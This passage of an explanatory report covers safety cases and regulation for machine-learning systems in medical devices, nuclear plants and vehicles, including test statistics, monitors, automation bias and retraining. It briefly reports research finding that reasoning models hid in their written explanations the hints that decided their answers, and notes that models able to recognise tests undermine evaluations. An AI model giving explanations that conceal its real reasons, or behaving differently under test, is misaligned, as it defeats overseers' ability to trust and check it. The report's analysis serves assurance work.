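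FDA reviewers compare a manufacturer's arguments with reports from pumps already in use. If the manufacturer argues that its battery warning gives nurses enough time to respond, but hospitals keep reporting pumps that stop without warning, the reviewer has good reason to reject the argument.

The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way. It also reflects the software of its time. The FDA lists software faults such as memory leaks, corrupted data and wrongly set alarm thresholds, but not training data with many clamped tubes and few slow clots. A manufacturer that put a machine-learning model in its alarm could use the same structure but would have to identify that hazard itself.

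### The draft guidance on AI software

The FDA has not extended its request for a safety case to AI devices in general. Its January 2025 draft proposal for them, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers describe the model, the data used to develop and test it, its performance in different groups of patients, the risks, and how they will monitor it after release. The draft includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits.

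This would at least make the chest-scan model's scarred-lung problem easier to find, because the manufacturer would report results for subgroups as well as the average. The reviewer would still have to work out how the manufacturer's documents fit together. A safety case would require the manufacturer to write down that reasoning, including why the test patients resemble those the device will be used on.

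The guidance is still a draft, which the FDA has marked "Not for Implementation". The agency has put the final version on the B-list of its planned publications, which is for documents it will publish if resources permit. It did finish its guidance on pre-approved plans for changing AI devices in August 2025.

### ISO 14971 and the manufacturer's own limit

Manufacturers in the United States and Europe usually manage risk according to ISO 14971, an international standard whose current edition dates from 2019. It defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. The manufacturer first decides what level of risk it will accept, then identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each, reduces the risks that are too high, and judges the remaining risk, both from each hazard and from the device as a whole. After release, the manufacturer must collect information from users and revisit its estimates.

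The standard distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which somebody is exposed to the hazard. An undetected blockage in the pump is a hazardous situation, but it doesn't harm every patient. Suppose a blockage occurs in 1 of 200 infusions, the alarm misses 1 blockage in 100, and 1 missed blockage in 10 causes serious injury. The risk of serious injury per infusion is then 1/200 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 200,000. If the company has decided to accept up to 1 serious injury per 100,000 infusions, the alarm is good enough.

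If the alarm uses a model that performs well on the test bench but misses 1 in 20 real clots, the risk rises to 1 in 40,000. The device then fails the company's own test, even if everything else in the calculation is correct.

ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer that cannot estimate the probability of harm to list the possible consequences and base its decisions on them. For a new model, this is often more honest than estimating a failure rate, because the figure for unfamiliar patients may be little more than a guess. It also tends to favour safeguards that work however often the model fails, such as a conventional pressure alarm alongside the AI-based one.

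The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk. Manufacturers set their own, under a policy that should reflect the law, the current state of technology and the concerns of the people affected, but a manufacturer could still choose a generous limit so that its device passes easily. An assessor who checks only whether the calculated risk is below the limit may miss the more important question of who chose the limit and why. The records in the risk management file supply much of what a safety case needs, but they need not include an overall argument that the device is safe.

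### European device law and the AI Act

EU law allows less discretion. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk ratio. They must first make the design safer, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then use warnings and training. For example, a manufacturer that could prevent its pump from releasing a sudden dose may not just warn nurses about it in the manual.

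The manufacturer of the chest-scan model should move from low to medium sensitivity, because this reduces missed cancers and adds few complications. Its duty stops there, because high sensitivity would worsen the balance between benefit and risk. Money plays no part in this reasoning, whereas manufacturers who follow ISO 14971 elsewhere have often treated expense as one reason why a further reduction is impracticable. But European manufacturers also have budgets, and an assessor can seldom tell whether they rejected a safer design for medical or financial reasons.

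Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes, or in a higher class if a mistake could cause serious or irreversible harm. For class IIa and above, a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence before the software can be sold. Notified bodies are independent organisations, many of them private companies. National authorities designate them, and manufacturers pay them for the assessments.

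This classification also determines whether the AI Act's strictest rules apply. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Unlike aircraft, devices fall directly under the Act, so their manufacturers will have to comply with both the Act and device law.

The EU's AI Act and its medical-device law overlap a good deal, because both require risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. The AI Act adds more specific duties on the quality of training data, automatic logs and human oversight. It also requires manufacturers to consider risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, as well as risks to health and safety. A manufacturer may keep one set of documents for both laws, and the notified body checks compliance with both in one assessment.

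As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone this to 2 August 2028. The European Commission also proposed a larger change in December 2025, which would treat medical devices more like aircraft by applying the AI Act's requirements to them through device law. The European Parliament and the member states would both have to agree.

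Some older software that manufacturers placed in the lowest class under earlier rules, with no outside assessment, may stay on sale until 31 December 2028. The manufacturer must have met certain conditions, including making no significant change to the software's design or purpose. This gives manufacturers a reason not to retrain an ageing model, even if retraining would make it more accurate.

### England's two safety cases

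England requires safety cases for digital health products, whether or not they contain AI, under two standards that have legal force through the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to assess the clinical risks of its product and write a safety case. DCB0160 requires each National Health Service (NHS) organisation that introduces the product to write another, covering its own staff, patients and computer systems. A clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety, must oversee the work. In July 2026, the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Adopters guidance* still told NHS organisations to follow both standards.

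The standards also cover software that is not a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's device regulator, does not treat software as a device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. A hospital that uses such a tool in patient care still needs both safety cases.

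If a tool of this kind wrote a seriously wrong note, such as "no allergy to penicillin" for a patient who has one, in 1 consultation out of 1,000, a hospital with 200,000 consultations a year would get about 200 such drafts. The manufacturer might argue in its safety case that doctors read each draft and catch 9 errors in 10, which would leave about 20 in the hospital's records. If the doctors have little time between patients and catch only half, about 100 would remain. The manufacturer cannot know which figure is right, so the hospital has to check the assumption in its own safety case. Without that check, nobody has shown that the safeguard in the manufacturer's case exists.

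The most detailed evidence on whether NHS organisations do this comes from Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. They sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, asking how many digital products each used and how many of those had the required safety cases. Of the 204 that replied, 178 reported using 14,747 products in total. This figure counts a product once for each organisation that used it.

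| Safety cases on record | Share of products with data |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| One of the two | 13.3% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

Only 13 organisations had both cases for every product they used, and 16 had neither case for any product. In the median organisation, 25.6% of products had both. The overall share is lower because organisations with many products tended to have both cases for a smaller share of them.

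Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that more than 10,000 products lack documented assurance. They seem to have applied the 70% to all 14,747 products, although the organisations that supplied usable compliance data accounted for only 9,292. The true total could be higher or lower, but compliance would look good only if the missing answers were very unusual. The survey covered all digital products and did not separate out AI. It also counted documents without judging their quality, so some of the 17.3% may have poor safety cases, and some products without one may be safe.

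Such work is meant to catch mistakes like the coding error in QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease. The error gave patients wrong scores, and clinicians had to review seven years of them. QRISK2 is a conventional formula, which is much easier to check than a neural network.

In August 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up in *BMJ Innovations*. Healthcare in Europe's *From bricks to clicks* reports that they blamed poor understanding of the standards, weak governance, ineffective procedures and a shortage of time. NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average. The average trust in the first study used about 107 products, which leaves fewer than three working days a year for each. The researchers thought the reported hours overstated the time available.

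No national body routinely monitors or enforces the standards. Unlike a British nuclear operator, an NHS trust can introduce a product without either safety case, and usually nobody outside the trust will notice. The researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals in England, to monitor and enforce the standards. They also propose that a central team assess the risks common to all users of a product, so each hospital could concentrate on its own circumstances.

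### The National Commission and the government's response

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA had set it up in September 2025 to advise on new rules for the whole UK. Two NHS doctors, Alastair Denniston and Henrietta Hughes, led the commission, which gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its main criticism was that current rules suit products that an assessor can judge reliably at a single point in time, while AI products may change quickly and perform differently from one hospital to another.

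Trials in the MHRA's AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox like those ONR has run for nuclear sites, support part of this assessment. After the second phase, MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) reported that developers can struggle to reproduce real-world performance in controlled settings, which makes monitoring after release critical.

The Commission's most novel proposal is staged authorisation, in which the MHRA would first allow a new model to be used under close supervision and tight restrictions, then authorise it more fully once it had proved safe in practice. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates used by British learner drivers. The first hospitals would have to show that they were ready to use AI safely.

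Each stage would need a different safety case. At first, the developer could claim only that the model is acceptably safe while a specialist checks every result. If the specialists checked 2,000 patients and found no serious error, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors was below about 1 in 670. That may be ample for continued supervised use, but if the NHS then used the model on a million patients without those checks, the same evidence would be compatible with up to 1,500 serious errors. The early hospitals would also probably have better equipment and more committed staff than later ones.

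The Commission's other central proposal is continuous monitoring for as long as a device is in use. It also wants manufacturers to report declining performance and to face fines if they break the law. Contracts would state which risks the manufacturer and the hospital must each control, and the public would have access to safety information. The Commission is concerned that many AI products are in Class I, the lowest-risk class, which generally requires only the manufacturer's own declaration. It thinks some of these products might need outside scrutiny before anyone uses them.

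The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 in its *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The response is a statement of policy and did not change the law. The Commission had no statutory powers, and the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still govern devices in Great Britain. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the first commitments and dates.

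| Subject | Accepted policy | Present law |
|---|---|---|
| Staged authorisation | The government will explore possible routes | No general staged route for AI devices |
| Continuous monitoring | The MHRA will test methods in the third phase of AI Airlock | Manufacturers must monitor devices after sale, under rules tightened in June 2025 |
| Changes to AI devices | Draft guidance by the end of December 2026 | The existing rules on device changes apply |
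| Classification | Consultation in 2027 | Many AI products remain in Class I by self-declaration |
| Stronger enforcement, including fines | Timetable due in a plan by spring 2027 | The MHRA keeps its existing powers |

A promise to "explore" is weaker than the headline acceptance suggests, and earlier plans have moved slowly. *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, from the UK government, refers to legislative changes for software and AI that ministers outlined in June 2022. More than four years later, the government is preparing to consult again on how to classify these products.

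The MHRA has begun to test the monitoring proposals. It opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock on the day of the government's response. Penfold (2026), in *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full*, reports that the results will inform the MHRA's guidance. Hospitals will have to do much of the monitoring themselves. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a charity that carried out research for the Commission, said the "real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems for it.

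## What can be shown about a model that cannot be inspected?

Nuclear, aviation and medical regulators all ask for tests, monitors and human checks when a system contains a machine-learning model, because nobody can tell from the model's parameters what it will do.

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, so a lack of understanding does not by itself rule out a safety case. But engineers normally use their knowledge of a design to infer, from a few tests, how it will behave in the many situations they have not tested. They cannot make this inference for a trained model, so they have to find a substitute.

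### Why one passed test says little about the next

A conventional program that stops a pump at 90 degrees needs only a few tests on either side of that temperature. Adelard points out that a few tests are enough only if the tester can identify the boundaries and the program behaves predictably between them. A model may meet neither condition.

Because the training data takes the place of a full specification, the model learns any labelling mistakes in it. Suppose the people who labelled the training images for a robot's camera marked every fully visible worker but skipped those half hidden behind a barrier. The model would be trained to ignore the half-hidden workers, although the operator expects it to detect them. If the same people labelled the test images, the test would count each miss as correct.

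Developers often split one collection of data into a training set and a test set, but testing this way cannot reveal a fault that both sets share. Adelard gives the example of a model meant to find anomalies in radiographs. If most of the positive examples came from one hospital, the model might learn to recognise the hospital's name on the image. It would then do well on test images from the same collection and badly elsewhere.

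The lack of traceability also makes errors hard to diagnose. If the model misses a crouching worker, the cause might be the posture, the shadow or the colour of the overalls, and the developer can only guess and run more tests. Hazard analysis is also harder, because engineers usually start by listing the ways each component can fail. Adelard notes that a model's failures are systematic in principle, but that treating them as random is more practical because nobody can describe in advance the inputs that cause them.

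A small change in the input can also change the answer abruptly. Most similar images get similar answers, but nobody can say where the exceptions are. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that passes its tests despite having two defects between the test cases. A developer who tests a crack detector at two brightness levels therefore cannot assume that it works at the level halfway between them.

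It is hard to infer from tests how software will behave on untested inputs, and AI makes this harder. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that engineers cannot assume continuity when they validate software. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 30, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a similar one. With conventional software, reviewers can use the specification and readable code to argue about what happens between the tests. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe how safety arguments for AI rely less on deduction and more on statistics because AI systems lack a full specification and stable right answers.

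### How many tests are enough?

A statistical argument doesn't require knowledge of how the model works internally. The model gets some fraction *p* of its inputs wrong, and the argument, like the one from the pump's 300 bench tests, depends on how likely a long run of correct answers would be if *p* were unacceptably high.

The chance that the model gets one input right is 1 − *p*. If outcomes are independent, the chance that it gets *n* inputs right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same relationship to calculate the chance of at least one failure, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* chooses *n* so that a model failing at that rate would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

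(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, this number is roughly 3/*p*. A single failure during the test raises it by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,000 |

The top row matches the weld-inspection target. Even a model that is better than its target can easily fail such a test. If the target is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the model's true rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. A model ten times better than the target has a 74% chance. A developer who wants to pass at the first attempt therefore needs a model much better than the claim it hopes to make.

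For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the limit for a catastrophic failure on an airliner, the same calculation gives about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 340 years, so nobody can confirm by testing that a system meets the limit. The limit is not absurdly strict, since Littlewood and Strigini calculate that it leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

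Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning, which updates an observer's prior belief with evidence. An observer who begins with no opinion and watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The observer needs either a billion hours of failure-free operation or strong prior grounds for confidence to give it an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing.

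A good record with earlier products gives less of that confidence than a developer might hope. By the same kind of reasoning, if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short, even assuming that it closely resembles the old ones.

Systems that make few decisions are easier to test. A flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second, so a tolerable failure rate per hour requires a tiny failure rate per input. A weld-inspection model may process only a few hundred films a week, and testers can run it on stored films much faster than that. Butler and Finelli note that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, so testing is then limited by the supply of films with known correct answers.

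### The assumptions behind the count

The arithmetic supports a safety claim only if the tests resemble real use, their outcomes are independent, somebody knows the right answer to each test, and the model stays the same. Any of these conditions can fail without anyone noticing.

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails once in 10,000 ordinary images but once in 10 when the road is flooded. Flooded roads make up 1 in 1,000 of the test images, but 1 in 50 of the images in the town where the car will operate. The detector fails on about 1 in 5,000 test images, and has a 55% chance of passing the test meant to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. In the town, it fails on about 1 in 480. The test was long enough for its target, but flooded roads were rarer in the test images than in the town.

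Good training practice can cause a similar mismatch. Adelard suggests that the training data for a leak detector might deliberately contain more leaks than occur in service, so that the model learns to recognise all kinds. If the developer draws the test data from the same mixture, the failure rate in testing will not match the rate in service unless someone corrects for the difference. A general-purpose model that can recognise tests also undermines the assumption that tests represent service.

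Video frames are often not independent samples. If a camera records 100 nearly identical frames of each pedestrian, 3,000 frames contain only 30 pedestrians. A developer who counts frames will claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, when the evidence may support only 1 in 10.

Labelling errors matter more as the target failure rate gets lower. If the people who label the images make a mistake once in 200, a model that fails once in 1,000 will appear to fail about six times as often. Someone can recheck those apparent failures by hand, but cases where the labeller and the model made the same mistake are harder to find because the test records them as successes. Adelard also points out that a person has to define or review most of the right answers, which limits how far developers can automate testing.

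Retraining creates a different model, so the test count starts again. Even for conventional software, repeated testing and repair brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testers had found the common faults first, so each remaining fault took longer to find and fixing it improved reliability less.

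### York's six-stage pattern

Tests alone cannot support a strong claim, so developers also have to argue that they built the model well. The fullest published pattern for this argument is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the work into six stages, each of which ends with a piece of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

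In stage 1, scoping, safety engineers decide what the wider system needs from the model. In one of the guidance's examples, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct positions. If the car also has radar, or a driver ready to brake, the engineers can set less demanding requirements for the model. They take the acceptable level of risk from existing systems, standards, or the views of experts and users. The argument then includes an explicit assumption that they have set the model's requirements correctly. This stage rests almost entirely on judgement, and most of the support for it belongs in the safety case for the whole car.

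In stage 2, the developer turns those needs into requirements that a computer can measure. For example, the model must place a feature within 5 pixels of its true position, or detect people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose. No calculation shows that 0.93 is safe, but experts can review the figure, or the developer can simulate a car whose detector only just meets it and count the collisions. The simulation is better evidence if the simulated traffic is realistic. The developer must also decide which errors matter most, since reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30.

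Stage 3 covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both sexes, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. Statistics can reveal such an imbalance, but experts first have to decide which conditions to check. If nobody lists pedestrians pushing bicycles, coverage figures won't show that the data lacks them.

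Labelling also requires judgement. In a study that the guidance cites, three retinal specialists first labelled eye images by majority vote and then settled their disagreements by adjudication. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the adjudicated labels, although the same specialists had produced both sets.

In stage 4, the developer trains the model and checks it on internal test data. There are many possible designs, and Adelard notes that developers often find the best settings by experiment. The justification may therefore be only that these settings performed best. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why they should work on a new kind of input.

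Stage 5 is verification, in which the developer checks the model against each requirement on a separate set of data. Mathematical proofs and the formula for counting tests are both used at this stage. This is the most measurable part of the argument, but its results depend on the requirements from stage 2 and the data from stage 3. For example, a detector could meet the 0.93 requirement even if the car needed 0.99.

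In stage 6, engineers install the model in the car and test the combination. They may find that the car's computer takes too long to produce an answer, a fault they would miss by testing the model alone. This stage again produces measurements, but somebody has to choose the driving scenarios.

AMLAS makes these judgements visible, so an assessor can ask why the developer chose 0.93 or who drew up the list of lighting conditions. It cannot turn the judgements into measurements. The whole-system safety case that Habli and colleagues propose includes an AMLAS argument about the model and a separate argument about backups, monitoring and human control.

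The original AMLAS guidance focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before release. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists AMLAS among several recent methods and reports that researchers have applied some of them to part of Baidu's open-source driving software and to other driving systems. These applications are evidence that a team can complete such a safety argument, but nobody has yet compared accident rates with and without one.

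### Explanations of a model's outputs

Some developers who cannot inspect a model try to explain its individual outputs instead. For an image, the explanation is often a heat map showing which pixels most influenced the answer. For a language model, it may be a written account of the reasoning.

A heat map can expose a bad model. If the bright patch falls on the hospital's name in the corner of a radiograph, the developer knows that the model has learned a shortcut and can reject the model. Sensible heat maps are much weaker evidence that a model is good, and they add little to the evidence from correct answers. A bright patch over a crack suggests that the crack influenced this answer, but not that the model would find a crack of a different shape.

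Adelard concluded in 2026 that an explanation is useful to an operator only if it is correct and understandable, and that current explanation methods do not meet this standard. It expects research to improve these methods, but doubts that a model trained on data can give a meaningful account of its own behaviour.

A model's written explanation can leave out the real reason for its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and examined the cases in which a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. In the rest, an assessor would have read plausible reasoning that omitted the hint that decided the answer. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to demonstrate that before using their explanations as evidence.

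Some models are simple enough for an assessor to understand directly. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the pressure is above a certain value, and an assessor can check every branch. Such models may be less accurate than a neural network, but if the loss is small, a developer could reasonably choose the tree for this transparency.

### Proofs about small networks

Researchers could prove some properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks because each has only five inputs. For networks that take images, developers usually have to settle for a narrower property, such as that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 2 percentage points never alters the answer for one particular photograph. Even for an image of 100 pixels, this covers 4% of each pixel's range, and so about 1 part in 10¹⁴⁰ (0.04¹⁰⁰) of all possible images. That fraction exaggerates the problem,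 because nearly all possible images are noise that no camera would record. But rain or a slight turn of the camera changes many pixels by much more than 2 points, so proofs about individual photographs give little assurance about ordinary changes on the road.

As the ACAS Xu work showed, a proof also applies only to a formal description of the product. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 1993 and added that a proof can contain an error. Computer checking has since greatly reduced that risk. They thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. The ACAS Xu results come closer to this assurance than anything available in 1993.

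For larger models, independent checkers have to rely almost entirely on tests, but a developer can still support part of the safety case with a proof, for example about a simple monitor or a small network with few inputs.

### Monitors and conventional backups

If the evidence about a model remains weak, the developer can design the system to depend less on the model, for instance by adding monitors. A light sensor can easily detect whether a camera has enough daylight. It is much harder to detect that an image is unlike the training data, because the detector has to learn from the same data and may have the same gaps. In 2026, Adelard advised against relying heavily on such detectors. It may be simpler to control the conditions, for instance by installing lamps so that the light never gets too low.

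Unless every output that a monitor allows is safe, the monitor needs test evidence of its own. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of the model's errors, the developer must test it on 29 errors and see it catch all of them. If the model fails once in 1,000 inputs, collecting 29 errors takes about 29,000 labelled tests, and a more reliable model would require even more. Artificial errors are easier to produce, but they may also be easier to catch than real ones.

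A conventional backup, such as the infusion pump's old pressure alarm, avoids some of this work because the developer only has to check that the model cannot silence or delay it. But many companies use AI because no conventional method can do the task. The system then needs a person who can take over or a safe state, such as stopping, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

### How well do people catch AI errors?

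Adelard considers human approval of key decisions the most realistic arrangement for most nuclear uses. The reviewer has to notice that something may be wrong, confirm it and prevent harm in the time available, but a wrong answer that looks plausible gives the reviewer no reason to start checking.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured how wrong suggestions affected 27 radiologists rating mammograms. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 45%.

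A developer might assume, as the maker of the hospital note-writing tool did, that reviewers catch 9 errors in 10. If they catch only 2 in 10, eight times as many errors get through. The experiment does not establish the rate for any particular hospital, but it makes 9 in 10 hard to accept without local evidence.

Training in AI does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which some AI-trained doctors received correct advice from a chatbot and others received advice containing deliberate errors. The first group scored about 85% for diagnosis and the second about 73%. No group worked without advice, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

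Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall. Adelard thinks operators should be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. That conflicts with one commercial reason for using AI, which is to employ less skilled and cheaper staff.

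Adelard suggests that an AI system could run alongside an operator and raise an alert when the two disagree. If the operator decides first, the model's answer cannot influence the initial judgement. The operator must still resolve each disagreement, and may start to ignore the alerts if most of them are false. This arrangement also saves less labour than having the operator only review the model's answers, so companies have a financial reason to avoid it.

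### Why the failure rates of layers do not simply multiply

If a model, a monitor and a human reviewer each fail once in 100 times, a developer can multiply the rates and claim a combined failure rate of one in a million only if the three fail independently. The same condition applies to the trip switch and the model at a nuclear plant.

Butler and Finelli show how much a failure estimate can depend on assuming that programs fail independently. In their example, three separately written programs run once a second and vote on each answer, and each program fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that two or more fail together in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli can say only that the chance is between zero and about 1 in 100.

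Programs written by separate teams do not necessarily fail independently. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the next program is more likely to fail on it too.

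The same thing can happen with a model and its safeguards. Suppose 2% of camera images are foggy, and each layer fails on half of the foggy images and none of the clear ones. Each layer then fails on 1 image in 100 overall. Even if chance alone decides which foggy images each layer gets wrong, the layers all fail on the same image far more often than multiplying their overall failure rates would suggest.

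| Layers | Failure rate by simple multiplication | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Model and monitor | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Model, monitor and human reviewer | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 400 |

The third layer was supposed to make the system 100 times safer, but it only halves the failure rate. A developer who tested each layer separately would measure a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each and would not see the problem.

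Detecting joint failures also requires very long tests. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two programs fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than independence would predict, yet engineers who tested the system for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure. They might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

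Extra layers are still worth having. *Modelling software design diversity*, a research review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that using different versions of a program increases reliability somewhat over a single version. For AI, Adelard warns that training several models on different subsets of the data, or on the same data in a different order, has unpredictable effects. It also leaves the most important shared causes of failure in place, such as a wrong label or a missing requirement. If no training image shows a worker under a tarpaulin, all the models may miss such a worker.

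Layers that work on different principles make a stronger safety argument. Fog that obscures a camera's view may also mislead a person watching its picture, but it does not affect a pressure mat on the floor. The mat can also fail, for example if a cable breaks, and the developer has to check that the two layers do not share a power supply or a computer. To claim that the system fails less than once in 10,000 times, the developer must either test the layers together on about 30,000 realistic cases or give the assessor a specific reason why the inputs that defeat one layer would not defeat the next.

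## What happens to the case when the system changes?

A test on 30,000 realistic cases supports a claim about one version of a model, used on inputs like those in the test. After approval, the developer may retrain the model, a supplier may replace it without telling the company that relies on it, or the model may keep learning in use. The inputs may also drift away from those in the test.

### Four kinds of change

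Suppose the infusion pump from the opening section now uses a machine-learning model to detect blockages. The claims in its safety case are that the alarm sounds within five minutes in at least 99 of 100 blockages, that a nurse hears it, and that the nurse reaches the pump within four more minutes.

| Change | Example | What loses support |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining | The maker adds recordings of slow clots and releases a new version | The detection rate, and perhaps the nurse's response time if extra false alarms teach staff not to hurry |
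| Learning during use | Each pump adjusts its parameters to its own ward | The detection rate, from the first adjustment onwards, and any claim that all pumps behave alike |
| Drift | The hospital buys softer tubing, in which pressure builds more slowly | The claim that bench tests resemble the ward, although the test report is still accurate |
| Supplier's unannounced update | The maker rents the model from another company, which replaces it overnight | Every claim based on tests of the old model, and the maker's claim to know which version is running |

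Planned retraining is the easiest kind of change to manage, because the developer can test the new version before releasing it. Nobody can test each new version of a pump that learns on the ward before it is used, and the pump can reinforce its own mistakes. If it misses a blockage that no nurse notices, it may store the recording as "clear" and learn to miss the next one. Adelard points out that the developer would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases. Adelard would restrict models that learn during use to systems where the other parts can tolerate anything the model does.

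Drift affects models more than conventional software. Training favours accuracy on common inputs, so the error rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs. According to Adelard, a developer can make a model more resilient by training it on more varied data, but the model may lose some accuracy. Drift can also be sudden. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that in April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital had switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the model was raising false alarms.

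After an unannounced update, the dutyholder may not know that its evidence is out of date. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen and colleagues asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released three months apart, whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of them were. The older version was right 84% of the time and the newer one 51%, about the same as random guessing. The dutyholder can reduce this risk by requiring its supplier to announce changes. It can also run the same stored inputs through the model every night and check whether the answers have changed.

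### Why retraining undermines old tests

A model uses the same parameters for every input, so an adjustment that corrects one answer can alter all the others. In a toy version of the pump's model, the score is the pressure times one parameter plus the rate of rise times another, and the alarm sounds if the score is above 10. Retraining changes the first parameter from 1 to 1.5 and the second from 2 to 1.3.

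| Blockage | Pressure | Rate of rise | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow clot | 6 | 1 | 8 (missed) | 10.3 (alarm) |
| Sudden kink | 3 | 4 | 11 (alarm) | 9.7 (missed) |

The developer fixed the slow clot as intended, but the pump now misses a kink that it used to catch. Anyone can see why when the model has two parameters, but nobody can work out in advance which answers will change when it has millions. Adelard notes that even changing the order of the training data can significantly affect the resulting model. It therefore expects any change to the training process to require complete revalidation, and sometimes a new hazard analysis if the tests reveal unfamiliar errors.

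The developer can rerun stored tests on a new version quickly, but a test set becomes less informative each time the developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 retrained versions each miss 1 blockage in 100. Any one of them has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 of the pump's tests. The chance that at least one passes is about 63% if their errors are independent, and lower if they share errors, as versions of the same model usually do. Even so, a developer who releases whichever version passes has much weaker evidence than passing 300 tests would normally provide.

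### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

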